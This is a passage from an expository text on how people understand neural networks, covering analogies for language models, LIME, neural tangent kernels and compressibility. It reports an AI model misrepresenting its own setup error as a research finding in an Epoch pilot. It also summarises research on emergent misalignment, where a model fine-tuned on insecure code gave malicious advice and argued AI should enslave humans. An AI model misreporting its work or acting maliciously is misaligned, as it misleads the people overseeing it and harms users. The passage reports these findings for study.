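The researchers gave these problems to 36 high school and college students who knew little physics, then asked how they had pictured electricity. Seven had consistently pictured flowing water and also understood how reservoirs behave, and eight had consistently pictured a moving crowd. As predicted, the water group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the crowd group did the reverse. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but the p-value based on its figures is about 0.053, just above the usual threshold. The evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from just 15 people.

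In an interview, one person who pictured electric current as flowing water thought that a pipe that splits and rejoins would work like "one big pipe of some obscure description", and wrongly predicted less current through parallel resistors. When the interviewer suggested picturing a crowd instead, the same person saw that two gates would let twice as many people through.

In a second experiment, 18 people each learned one of three analogies from a one-page description: water from a reservoir, water driven by a pump, or mice running through gates while a loudspeaker urged them on. For parallel resistors, 93% of the mouse group's answers put the current at or above its original level, compared with 63% for the two water groups. For parallel batteries, only 40% of the reservoir group's answers gave the correct voltage, compared with 64% for the mouse group, although Gentner and Gentner had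 expected the reservoir group to do better.

The reason was that people didn't understand reservoirs. When the researchers asked directly about the flow of water or mice, each group got between 32% and 42% right. Many people believe that water leaves the source strongly and weakens along the pipe, and they made the same mistake about current. An analogy can only carry over what a person already believes about the base, including their mistakes.

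### The next-word predictor

A phone's autocomplete takes the text so far, ranks possible next words and adds the one the user picks. A language model also ranks possible next words, adds one and repeats, so this part of the comparison is literally true. The comparison leads people to expect a model to do better when the right answer is a common piece of text.

In 2023, Thomas McCoy and colleagues confirmed this by testing GPT-4 on a simple cipher that replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the decoded text was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The decoding steps are the same in both cases, so someone who thought of GPT-4 as an ordinary program that applies a rule would have expected no difference.

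A language model outputs one word at a time, but its computation at each step can take later words into account. The comparison with autocomplete therefore fails when people assume that the model, like autocomplete, doesn't plan ahead. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku with a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which then ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

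Language models can do more than repeat or rearrange what others have written, although people tend to infer that a text predictor cannot. In 2026, models proved famous mathematical conjectures with no existing proofs to copy. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and had already helped to solve long-open problems. Developers also train current models to get answers right, so the scores these models give to words are no longer simply estimates of what a human writer would put next.

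### The actor and the character

*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, 2023) instead compares the model to an actor playing a character, which is the assistant that users talk to. The conversation so far is the script. If a chatbot says that it is afraid of being switched off, this may be because characters in its situation say such things in many of the stories the model learned from. Someone who uses this comparison will expect the wording of a conversation to affect what the character says next, and won't take the chatbot's statement as good evidence of fear.

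Characters also have traits that go together, much like Gentner's connected relations. This suggests that changing one trait of a model's character could change others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards, it sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans when asked about things unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally insecure, but writing it for a class does not suggest a malicious character.

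*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, found a possible cause inside such models. One feature responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and strengthening it made a model give more malicious answers. This supports the comparison better than the behaviour alone does, because the feature is something in the network that could correspond to a character.

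However, the comparison generally didn't help people predict Betley's result, even though it fits in hindsight. Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and those researchers rated the actual results as very surprising.

The game of twenty questions shows a limit of comparing a chatbot to an actor. An actor playing someone who has thought of an object could choose one and answer accordingly. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot need not have settled on any object. If a user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. They therefore describe the model as playing many possible characters at once, with each answer ruling some of them out. A model that can write private notes could record its choice, so people need to know about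 the setup as well as the model.

The comparison is also a poor guide to ability. An actor who plays a mathematician usually can't prove theorems, but a model playing a helpful mathematician may well produce a correct proof.

### The human expert

People often judge a model as they would a person. If a colleague solves a hard physics problem, we assume they can also do the simple algebra it required, because human skills tend to be correlated. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people make such inferences about language models.

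Online participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to another question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, 57 on school and professional subjects and 22 designed to be hard for language models. People did not change their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs for which they would, and used those pairs more often. In total, they collected 18,972 examples.

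People's inferences were fairly consistent. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time. It predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). People inferred little about a harder question from success on an easy one, but failure on the easy question made them doubt the model. One participant explained, "This question is just math, it should know".

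These rules work better for people than for models. In a smaller experiment on chemistry and logic questions, participants knew that some answers came from humans and some from AI, but not which. Their predictions about humans were better calibrated, and the more confident ones were more often right. For models, the link between confidence and accuracy was less clear. Llama-2 70B, for example, calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also kept track of players changing positions in a football match, then failed an almost identical problem.

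Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux similarly found, in experiments reported in 2024, that people expected problems that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too. People also inferred too much from AI's failures on problems that are easy for humans.

Such inferences can make a stronger model less useful than a weaker one if they lead users to expect abilities it lacks. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who realises that the weaker model can do only arithmetic will ask it only arithmetic questions and get every answer right. A user who assumes that the stronger model can do all of mathematics, and asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, will get a third of the answers wrong.

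To measure this in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored people's expectations with the formula

$$\text{score} = y\,b + \alpha(1-y)(1-b).$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, $b$ is the chance people give it of being right, and $\alpha$ is how much weight errors receive. Someone who uses $\alpha = 1$ should rely on the model whenever they think it has at least a 50% chance of being right. With $\alpha = 99$, as might suit medical advice, they should require 99%. The researchers averaged the scores over pairs of questions and rescaled them so that 1 is the best possible. These are the results for four of the eight models:

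| Confidence required | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models when the penalty for errors was small and the worst when it was largest. This is probably because GPT-4 correctly answers more of the questions people see first, so they already have high expectations of it when it makes a mistake.

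In the last row, where $\alpha$ is 99, nearly the whole score comes from questions the model gets wrong, and reflects how much people doubted it on those questions. A score of about 0.38 means that people gave the model roughly a 60% chance of being right when it was going to fail. GPT-4 scored only 0.013 below Alpaca, and the researchers used BERT to estimate people's beliefs for this calculation. The results are therefore better evidence that people were overconfident about all the models than that they were especially overconfident about GPT-4.

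Models are now far more capable, but their abilities still don't combine as an expert's would. The research group Epoch AI tests them on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Most people would expect someone who can help solve long-open mathematical problems to notice this mistake.

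The next round, in November, included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. This is partly due to how Epoch chooses tasks. It had already removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower on the work tasks.

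If language models are like people, we should expect some unevenness in their abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but scored lower than Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Two human specialists could easily differ in the same way. It is more surprising when a model does expert work and then misses a flaw that a beginner would see.

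In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, describes such a case. He asked Fable 5.2 for an enjoyable online version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major factual errors in the result, which would probably have taken people months to make. But the first version was a dull fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. The model didn't notice either problem by itself, but fixed each within minutes once Mollick pointed it out. Mollick writes that the gaps in models' abilities are harder to describe now that they no longer consist of simple errors. This change also makes the gaps harder for users to predict.

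### The brain

The units of neural networks take their name and rough design from neurons. Researchers have developed this comparison furthest for image classifiers, matching each layer to a region of the ventral visual stream, the brain pathway that recognises objects. Early regions respond to simple features such as edges and later ones to whole objects, so a person can expect the same order in a network's layers. Some networks do have this order. In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo showed that such networks can also predict visual neurons' responses to new images much better than traditional models can.

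Neuroscientists mainly use the comparison to learn about the brain from networks. They disagree about whether a network that predicts neural activity also explains vision. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues set out both sides. Supporters say that a network can capture how the visual system is organised without matching every detail. Critics reply that the network only provides predictions, and that scientists may end up explaining one thing they don't understand with another.

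Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, respond to a related argument by the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta that models of the brain provide less understanding as they predict better. They grant that a model may become harder to understand as its predictions improve, but argue that neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and can still learn about it from a complicated model if they combine the results with other evidence. This is a reasonable defence of using networks in neuroscience, but it doesn't make the networks easier to understand.

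Like the people who learned about reservoirs, someone who tries to understand a network by comparing it with the brain has little knowledge to carry over if they don't know how the brain recognises a cat. Many will rely instead on their own experience of seeing, which can mislead them. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that named one of the two animals or objects in an image, people chose the one that matched the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, chose it about 22% of the time, and usually answered "elephant" for such a cat.

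This difference depends on training. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same kind of network on pictures with misleading textures, it relied much more on shape. Colaço and colleagues therefore treat texture bias as an objection to particular networks and claims about them, not to every comparison with the brain. The digit network that could learn from scrambled images is a more basic exception, because its design ignores which pixels are neighbours.

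### Analogies with stated limits

All four comparisons lead to some false predictions, but so does every scientific model if people take all of it literally. Colaço and colleagues argue that a model only has to be accurate about the features people attribute to the system. Nobody who compares a network with the visual system thinks a layer has as many units as a brain region has neurons. Researchers can also claim that both process images in a similar order without claiming that they learn in the same way.

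On this view, an objection counts only if it concerns something people claimed. The cat with elephant skin does not refute the claim about the order of processing. A 2022 experiment by Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love is more relevant. They fed recorded brain activity into a network and found that even activity from early visual regions supported its classifications only when they put it into a late layer. This result is evidence against matching each layer with the corresponding brain region.

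The same defence applies to language models. If someone asks a model to decode a message that makes an odd statement, thinking of the model as a text predictor helps them foresee that it may replace the statement with a more likely one, even if the comparison is wrong about planning. If they ask it to continue a story told by a careless student, they can think of it as playing a character and expect more mistakes than it would otherwise make. They don't need one comparison that is right about everything, just as a student of electricity can picture batteries as reservoirs and resistors as gates.

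But people have to recognise in advance which comparison to use. This is easy with electricity, because anyone can see whether a part is a battery or a resistor. A rule like "The model works like an expert, except where judgement matters" is much harder to apply, because people may not realise that setting up a pilot experiment requires judgement. The limits of a comparison also go out of date. Someone who learned in 2024 that models fail at basic arithmetic would now be too cautious, and someone who learned from Epoch's tests that models can't make an acceptable chart would have been wrong within months.

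Researchers could test how much these comparisons help by repeating the electricity experiment with language models. They could teach one group to think of a model as a text predictor and another to think of it as a character, then ask both to predict its answers to unlikely ciphers and in repeated games of twenty questions. If people use the comparisons to reason about the model, the two groups should make different mistakes. The researchers would also have to check what each group believes about autocomplete and actors, because a false belief about either would carry over to their beliefs about the model.

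## Replacing a network with a simpler system that is already understood

A stand-in model is a simple, already understood model that people use in place of a complex one. If researchers derive it from the network's own mathematics, they can sometimes work out where the two will differ. People who compare a language model with autocomplete or an actor have to discover for themselves where the comparison fails.

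The usual method is to replace a curve with the straight line that touches it at one point, much as a town map treats the ground as flat because the Earth hardly curves over a few kilometres. A network's output depends on both its input and its weights. With the weights fixed, the line approximates how a finished network responds to inputs near a particular one. Researchers can also hold the input fixed and vary the weights to approximate how the output changes during training, as long as the weights stay near their starting values.

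### A straight line near one input

Suppose a network has learned to multiply two numbers, so that $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$. At the input (1, 2) the output is 2. A small increase in $x_1$ raises the output by twice as much, because $x_2$ is 2. A small increase in $x_2$ raises it by the same amount, because $x_1$ is 1. The linear stand-in is therefore

$$2 + 2(x_1 - 1) + (x_2 - 2).$$

The stand-in gives 2.2 at (1.1, 2), which matches the network's output exactly. At (3, 4) it gives 8, but the network outputs 12. The error is always $(x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 2)$, so it is zero if only one input changes from (1, 2), however large the change. Both give 20 at (10, 2), for example. Anyone who knows this can rely on the stand-in when one input changes and distrust it when both change a lot.

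The stand-in also depends on where it touches the curve. Near (1, 2), $x_1$ matters twice as much as $x_2$, but near (2, 1) it matters half as much. Someone who concluded from the first stand-in that $x_1$ is the more important input would be wrong near (2, 1).

### How LIME fits a stand-in

The slope for a single pixel tells people very little. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, one of the few methods that helped people in Hase and Bansal's experiment. It builds a stand-in from parts of the input that people recognise:

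1. Divide the input into parts, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with some parts removed at random.
3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Fit a simple model to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original.

The chosen stand-in, $\xi(x)$, is the one that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2.$$

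Here $f$ is the network, $g$ is a candidate stand-in, $z$ is an altered copy of the original $x$, and $z'$ lists the parts of $x$ that $z$ still contains. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ is close to 1 for copies similar to $x$ and falls towards 0 for very different ones. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. For a linear model, it can be the number of non-zero weights. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes/no questions, so for a tree it can be the number of questions in the longest series.

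In one test, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation for one message listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Someone who knows this can predict that the classifier will do badly on messages from elsewhere.

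LIME is less helpful when the effect of one part of the input depends on another. Suppose a network gives each version of a restaurant review the following probability of being positive, and we approximate the network with a linear model that has one weight for "not" and one for "bad".

| Text | Network | Stand-in, all versions count equally | Stand-in, last version ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food was not bad | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
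| The food was bad | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| The food was not | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| The food was | 0.6 | 0.35 | −0.4 |

If all four versions of the review count equally, "not" gets a weight of 0.2 and "bad" gets 0, although removing "bad" lowers the network's output from 0.8 to 0.3. If the fit ignores the version furthest from the original, the weights are 0.7 and 0.5. These weights give the correct output when either word is removed alone, but an impossible probability when both are removed. The weights therefore depend heavily on the size of the neighbourhood, which a person can't tell from the weights themselves.

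A decision tree that checks whether "bad" is present and then whether "not" is present reproduces all four outputs. But a tree with a separate ending for every combination of ten words would have 1,024 endings. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) describe this in *Explaining Explanations in AI* as a trade-off between a stand-in's simplicity, its accuracy and the number of inputs it covers.

Chance also affects the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the random choice of altered copies as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. SHAP, a related method that uses game theory to divide the credit for an output among the features, has a similar problem when it is approximated. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives an example in which two runs on the same model and data identified different features as important.

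### The same approximation near the starting weights

To apply the straight line to training, consider a tiny network that multiplies its input $x$ by one weight, $u$, and then by another, $v$. Its output is $uvx$. If the weights start at $u = 1$ and $v = 2$, the linear stand-in is

$$\big[\,2 + 2(u - 1) + (v - 2)\,\big]\,x.$$

This is the earlier formula with weights in place of inputs, and it fails in the same way. If training moves the weights to 3 and 4, the network multiplies its input by 12, but the stand-in multiplies it by 8.

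For a network with any number of weights, written together as $\theta$ and starting at $\theta_0$, the stand-in is

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x; \theta) = f(x; \theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0)$ lists how fast the output for $x$ changes as each weight increases. The dot means that we multiply matching entries of the two lists and add the results.

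Suppose the training examples are $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the network's error on the $i$th is $e_i$, its output minus the correct answer. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \sum_i e_i\, \nabla_\theta f(x_i; \theta_0).$$

Putting this change into the stand-in gives the change in its output for any input $x$:

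$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_i K(x, x_i)\, e_i, \qquad K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x'; \theta_0).$$

The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It measures how much correcting the output for one input also changes the output for another. If $K$ is large for two images of a 4, training on one will strongly affect the network's answer for the other. The stand-in uses the gradients at the starting weights throughout, so its kernel never changes. The weights no longer appear in the calculation, which becomes a form of linear regression, a method statisticians understand very well.

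### Why a network learns some patterns first

Suppose two training examples each have a kernel value of 5 with themselves and 4 with each other. The outputs start at 0, the correct answers are 3 and 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. After one step, the first output is 0.1 × (5 × 3 + 4 × 1) = 1.9 and the second is 0.1 × (4 × 3 + 5 × 1) = 1.7. Their average, 1.8, is already close to the correct average of 2, but the outputs differ by only 0.2, while the correct answers differ by 2. After ten steps, the average is almost exactly right, but the outputs are about 2.65 and 1.35, a difference of only 1.3.

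The stand-in learns what the examples have in common first because a correction to either one helps with both. Corrections to the difference mostly cancel out. In general, the errors can be split into patterns that the kernel simply multiplies by a number $\lambda$. After $t$ steps, the fraction of such a pattern that remains is

$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^t.$$

In the example, $\lambda$ is 9 for the shared part and 1 for the difference, so each step removes 90% of the shared error but only 10% of the error in the difference. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that this kind of analysis, applied to realistic data, explains why networks tend to learn simple functions that carry over to new cases.

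The straight line can stay accurate throughout training if a network is very wide, with very many units in each layer. Suppose a network has 10,000 weights, each about 1 in size, and changing any one of them changes the output by 0.01 times as much. Moving each weight by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output then raises it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, although each weight has changed by only about 1%. Researchers call this lazy training. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models are close to lazy training during fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a task.

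### When the network changes its internal features

A lazy network's hidden activations barely change during training, so it can only combine the features it had by chance at the start. Most useful networks develop new features. Nanda's network, for example, arranged its numbers on circles, which could not have formed under lazy training because each number would have kept almost the same random activations. Estimates of how much data a real network needs also tend to be too high when they are based on a lazy network, because it can't adapt its features to the task. According to Zhao, a theorem about lazy training may explain why a wide network reaches a solution without explaining how it learns features.

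Simon and colleagues show both kinds of training in a single network by repeating an experiment from 2019. A network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When the researchers multiplied its output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the directions used by the three units. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell, because with a large multiplier tiny changes to the weights are enough to correct the output. Someone who knows this can roughly predict, without tracking any weights, whether a network will develop new features.

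### Deep linear networks

Another stand-in lets the weights move as far as they like but simplifies the network. A deep linear network has several layers of weights but leaves out the rule that turns negative sums into zero:

$$f(x) = W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1 x.$$

Each $W$ is the table of weights for one layer. Together, the layers can compute only what a single layer could, so a deep linear network would be a poor choice for most real tasks. But its training is nonlinear, because the weights multiply one another.

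In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the training equations exactly for certain simple data and starting weights. They found that such a network learns the patterns linking inputs to outputs one after another, starting with the strongest. The tiny network $uvx$ shows why. Suppose that $u$ and $v$ start out equal, and training should bring their product, $a = uv$, to a target strength $s$. Each weight changes at a rate equal to the other weight times the remaining error, $s - a$. The product therefore grows at the rate

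$$\frac{da}{dt} = (u^2 + v^2)(s - a) = 2a(s - a).$$

If $a$ starts near zero, it grows very slowly, then quickly, then slows as it approaches $s$. If two separate patterns have strengths of 4 and 1, and $a$ starts at 0.001 for both, the network has learned over 99.9% of the stronger pattern by time 2, but only about 5% of the weaker one by then and about 96% by time 5.

Suppose a network is learning the properties of living things. The difference between animals and plants affects many properties and forms a strong pattern, while the difference between a robin and a canary affects few. We should expect the network to treat all animals alike for a while, then fairly suddenly start to distinguish the robin from the canary.

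The neural tangent kernel also predicts that strong patterns are learned first, but with a fixed kernel even the weak ones make their fastest progress at the start. In the tiny network, the size of the kernel, $u^2 + v^2$, grows as the network learns, which causes the delay. The delay depends on the starting weights. If both patterns start a thousand times smaller, at 0.000001, the gap between the times at which they are half learned grows from about 2.4 to 5.0.

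### What the solvable cases predict

Simon and colleagues compare these stand-ins to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly and use as a guide to other atoms. Ordinary networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, as researchers would expect from both stand-ins. When a network stays close to its linear approximation, researchers can predict the average error on new examples quite accurately from the kernel and the structure of the data.

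The theory has also had a practical use. Developers usually adjust the learning rate when they make a network wider, and trial runs on a large network take a lot of computation. By studying how very wide networks can avoid lazy training, researchers found a way to scale the weights and learning rates with width so that the best base learning rate stays nearly the same. Developers can find this rate on a small network and use it on a large one. The proof applies to infinitely wide networks, so it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well in practice.

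Researchers have solved some special cases in which both the training and the learned function are nonlinear, but they have no general model of this kind. The loss of a large model falls in a regular way as its size and training data increase, but researchers can't reliably calculate the rate from theory.

The predictions also concern averages, speeds and error rates. Simon and colleagues accept that such a theory is too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. Someone who knows the digit network's kernel may be able to predict how quickly its errors will fall, but they would need to look at particular images to learn that it confuses narrow 0s with 1s.

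### Whether a false stand-in can give understanding

All these stand-ins are false as descriptions of the network. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks this is a serious problem when decisions affect people's lives. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that such explanations "must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful one would equal the original model and could replace it. If a stand-in agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are incorrect, and users can't tell which.

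A simpler model may closely match the outputs of the system it replaces but work differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a person will be arrested after release from jail or prison. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a linear model could use race to reproduce much of the output of a program that doesn't use it. Someone who trusted the linear model would expect the score to change if only a person's race changed, and might be wrong. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

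Rudin instead proposes using a model that is simple from the start. Three rules about age and past crimes are about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of those entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Rudin finds that complex models often have little or no advantage when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and past crimes.

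This is a strong argument about what courts should use, but a simple replacement doesn't help people understand the original. Two yes/no models that are each right 70% of the time can disagree about as many as 60% of people. Equally accurate models can also rely on different facts. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) trained several accurate models on the same task and found that SHAP ranked the features differently for different models. For some tasks, such as translating a novel or writing software, nobody has a short list of rules that could replace the network.

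Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that LIME's model can give people significant understanding of a network even though it computes something different and sometimes disagrees with the network. Scientists learn a great deal from idealisations, which are deliberate falsehoods that make a model easier to use. For instance, to explain why vampire bats share food, biologists use a model in which the bats reproduce asexually and their population is infinite. These assumptions are plainly false, but they remove complications that would hide the long-term benefit of sharing with bats that share in return.

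According to Fleisher, LIME offers three benefits of idealisation. It simplifies the network, marks some features as unimportant by setting their weights to zero, and focuses on small changes, which are often the ones people can make. A loan applicant, for example, may care more about the effect of a slightly higher income than that of a completely different financial history. Fleisher regards these benefits as evidence, but not proof, of a good idealisation. He also admits that current methods often disagree with one another, so successful uses may be rare.

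He shows that a false stand-in can help, but his comparison with physics is weaker for weights of zero. Physicists know that the forces they leave out of the ideal gas law make little difference at low pressure. But in the restaurant review, LIME could give "bad" a weight of zero because two large effects cancelled out.

### Separating idealisation from deception

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposes a way to tell helpful falsehoods from misleading ones. Sullivan uses Strevens's standard that a model may distort only what makes no difference to the result. A Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution failed this standard in 2021. It assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further, which made the calculations easier but put too much of the blame on farms.

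Sullivan turns this standard into two possible tests for stand-ins. The first requires the stand-in to give the same output as the network for every input. Sullivan cites a 2019 study in which even the best method reached only about 85% agreement. The second requires the network's decision to stay the same when any features the stand-in treats as irrelevant are removed. The stand-in that gives "bad" a weight of zero fails, because the review goes from positive to negative when that word is missing. In 2024, Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied the second test. But other researchers had made both LIME and SHAP hide the feature that mattered most, which suggests the methods would not pass reliably.

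Whether a distortion matters also depends on what people want to know. Some methods identify the smallest change that would have got a rejected applicant a loan, such as paying off a debt. This can be good advice even if the applicant's race affected the decision more, but it would then be a misleading account of how the model works. Similarly, lazy training is a reasonable idealisation for explaining why a very wide network fits its training data, but a bad one for explaining how a network came to detect cars.

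Sullivan suggests using several imperfect stand-ins for a network together, as chemists use two incompatible models of the bonds between atoms. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* also recommends a collection of explanations. This would make it easier to notice what one method misses, but people would need a rule for weighing explanations that conflict. Sullivan warns that several explanations can confuse users, and thinks this approach may suit engineers who check models more than it suits the general public.

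### Knowing where a stand-in holds

Mittelstadt and colleagues also compare stand-ins with scientific models, but their conclusion is more cautious than Fleisher's. Engineers can safely use Newton's physics because they know it fails at very high speeds and very small scales. Similarly, people can rely on a stand-in only if they know where it is accurate, where it breaks down and where nobody has checked. This division follows Hesse's account of analogy. People can use a stand-in within its known limits to answer many "what if" questions for themselves, but if they don't know those limits, it may be worse than no explanation.

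This requirement also answers part of Rudin's objection. Agreement of 90% is a serious problem if the errors could be anywhere, but much less so if they all occur for applicants under 21 and users know it. A single figure for agreement doesn't show where the errors are, and it can change when the mix of inputs changes. A stand-in that is wrong only about a group making up 2% of applicants agrees with the model 98% of the time, but if that group grows to 30%, agreement falls to 70%, although neither the model nor the stand-in has changed. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* proves a general result of this kind.

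Researchers can check the limits of stand-ins based on the starting weights fairly directly, by measuring how much the hidden activations change during training. LIME can calculate how well its model fits the altered copies, but that measure covers only the neighbourhood the copies came from. Mittelstadt and colleagues complained in 2018 that researchers generally avoided testing where their approximations hold.

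A full statement of the limits might also be too long to use. The one for the restaurant review is short, saying only that the weights of 0.7 and 0.5 are right for removing either word but not both. But a review of 200 words has 19,900 pairs, any of which might interact. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a general dilemma in which explanations faithful to the model may be unusable, while those that people find natural may have little to do with what the model did.

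## Reasoning about training when the finished network is too complex

A stand-in model can need so many exceptions that nobody can use it. Some researchers expect any faithful account of a large network to be too long to use as well, because the network has absorbed a huge number of separate facts. If they are right, people may be able to predict more about the network's behavior by reasoning about how developers trained it than by studying the finished network.

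### Why a faithful account may be very long

A network that learns to recognise objects can be defined in fewer than 100 lines of code that students can understand. The trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, say that nobody they know feels they understand how it works. They attribute the difference to compressibility, or how far a description can be shortened without losing what matters.

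Lillicrap and Kording's first example is tic-tac-toe. It has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody knows how many rules a perfect Go player would need, but Lillicrap and Kording expect that any small set of them would leave out a lot of useful information.

The length of a full account of what a network has learned depends more on how much of the subject is arbitrary than on the number of possible cases, such as possible games. Adding modulo a billion has a billion billion possible sums, but the rule fits on one line. Lillicrap and Kording point out that adults know many things about balloons: they are made of rubber or foil, clowns often hold them, and a famous song has red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, so a full account has to list them all.

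A counting argument shows why arbitrary information can't be shortened. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ zeros and ones, but fewer than $2^{n-k}$ strings with fewer than $n-k$ digits. Even if every shorter string described a different longer one, the share of strings that could be shortened by more than $k$ digits would be less than

$$\frac{2^{n-k}}{2^n} = \frac{1}{2^k}.$$

For $k = 10$, that is less than one in a thousand. A network's weights are not random, so they can be compressed to some extent. But Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that people couldn't understand the compressed versions.

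Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar argument about current models in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation people can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, developers would not have needed such a large model. A short explanation also leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The original indirect-object circuit for GPT-2 small, for example, reproduced few of the model's errors.

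This is a strong argument against a complete account that could replace the network. Lillicrap and Kording want such an account, one from which people could write a working network by hand. Qualitative understanding requires much less. For example, a person can know that heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside it without knowing where any molecule is.

Lillicrap and Kording consider the comparison with a gas and reject it for brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of everything since birth. The same is largely true of a network's weights, which record what it learned. Averaging over the weights would lose specific facts, such as those about balloons, but might preserve broad tendencies. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend looking for these tendencies in patterns across many units,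 much as meteorologists forecast the weather without following molecules.

### Simple parts in a complex whole

A network can use a simple method for some tasks even if no short account covers everything it does. For example, the network that learned to add modulo 113 replaced its memorised sums with a method that one formula describes. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), networks that suddenly change from memorising to generalising usually become less complex internally.

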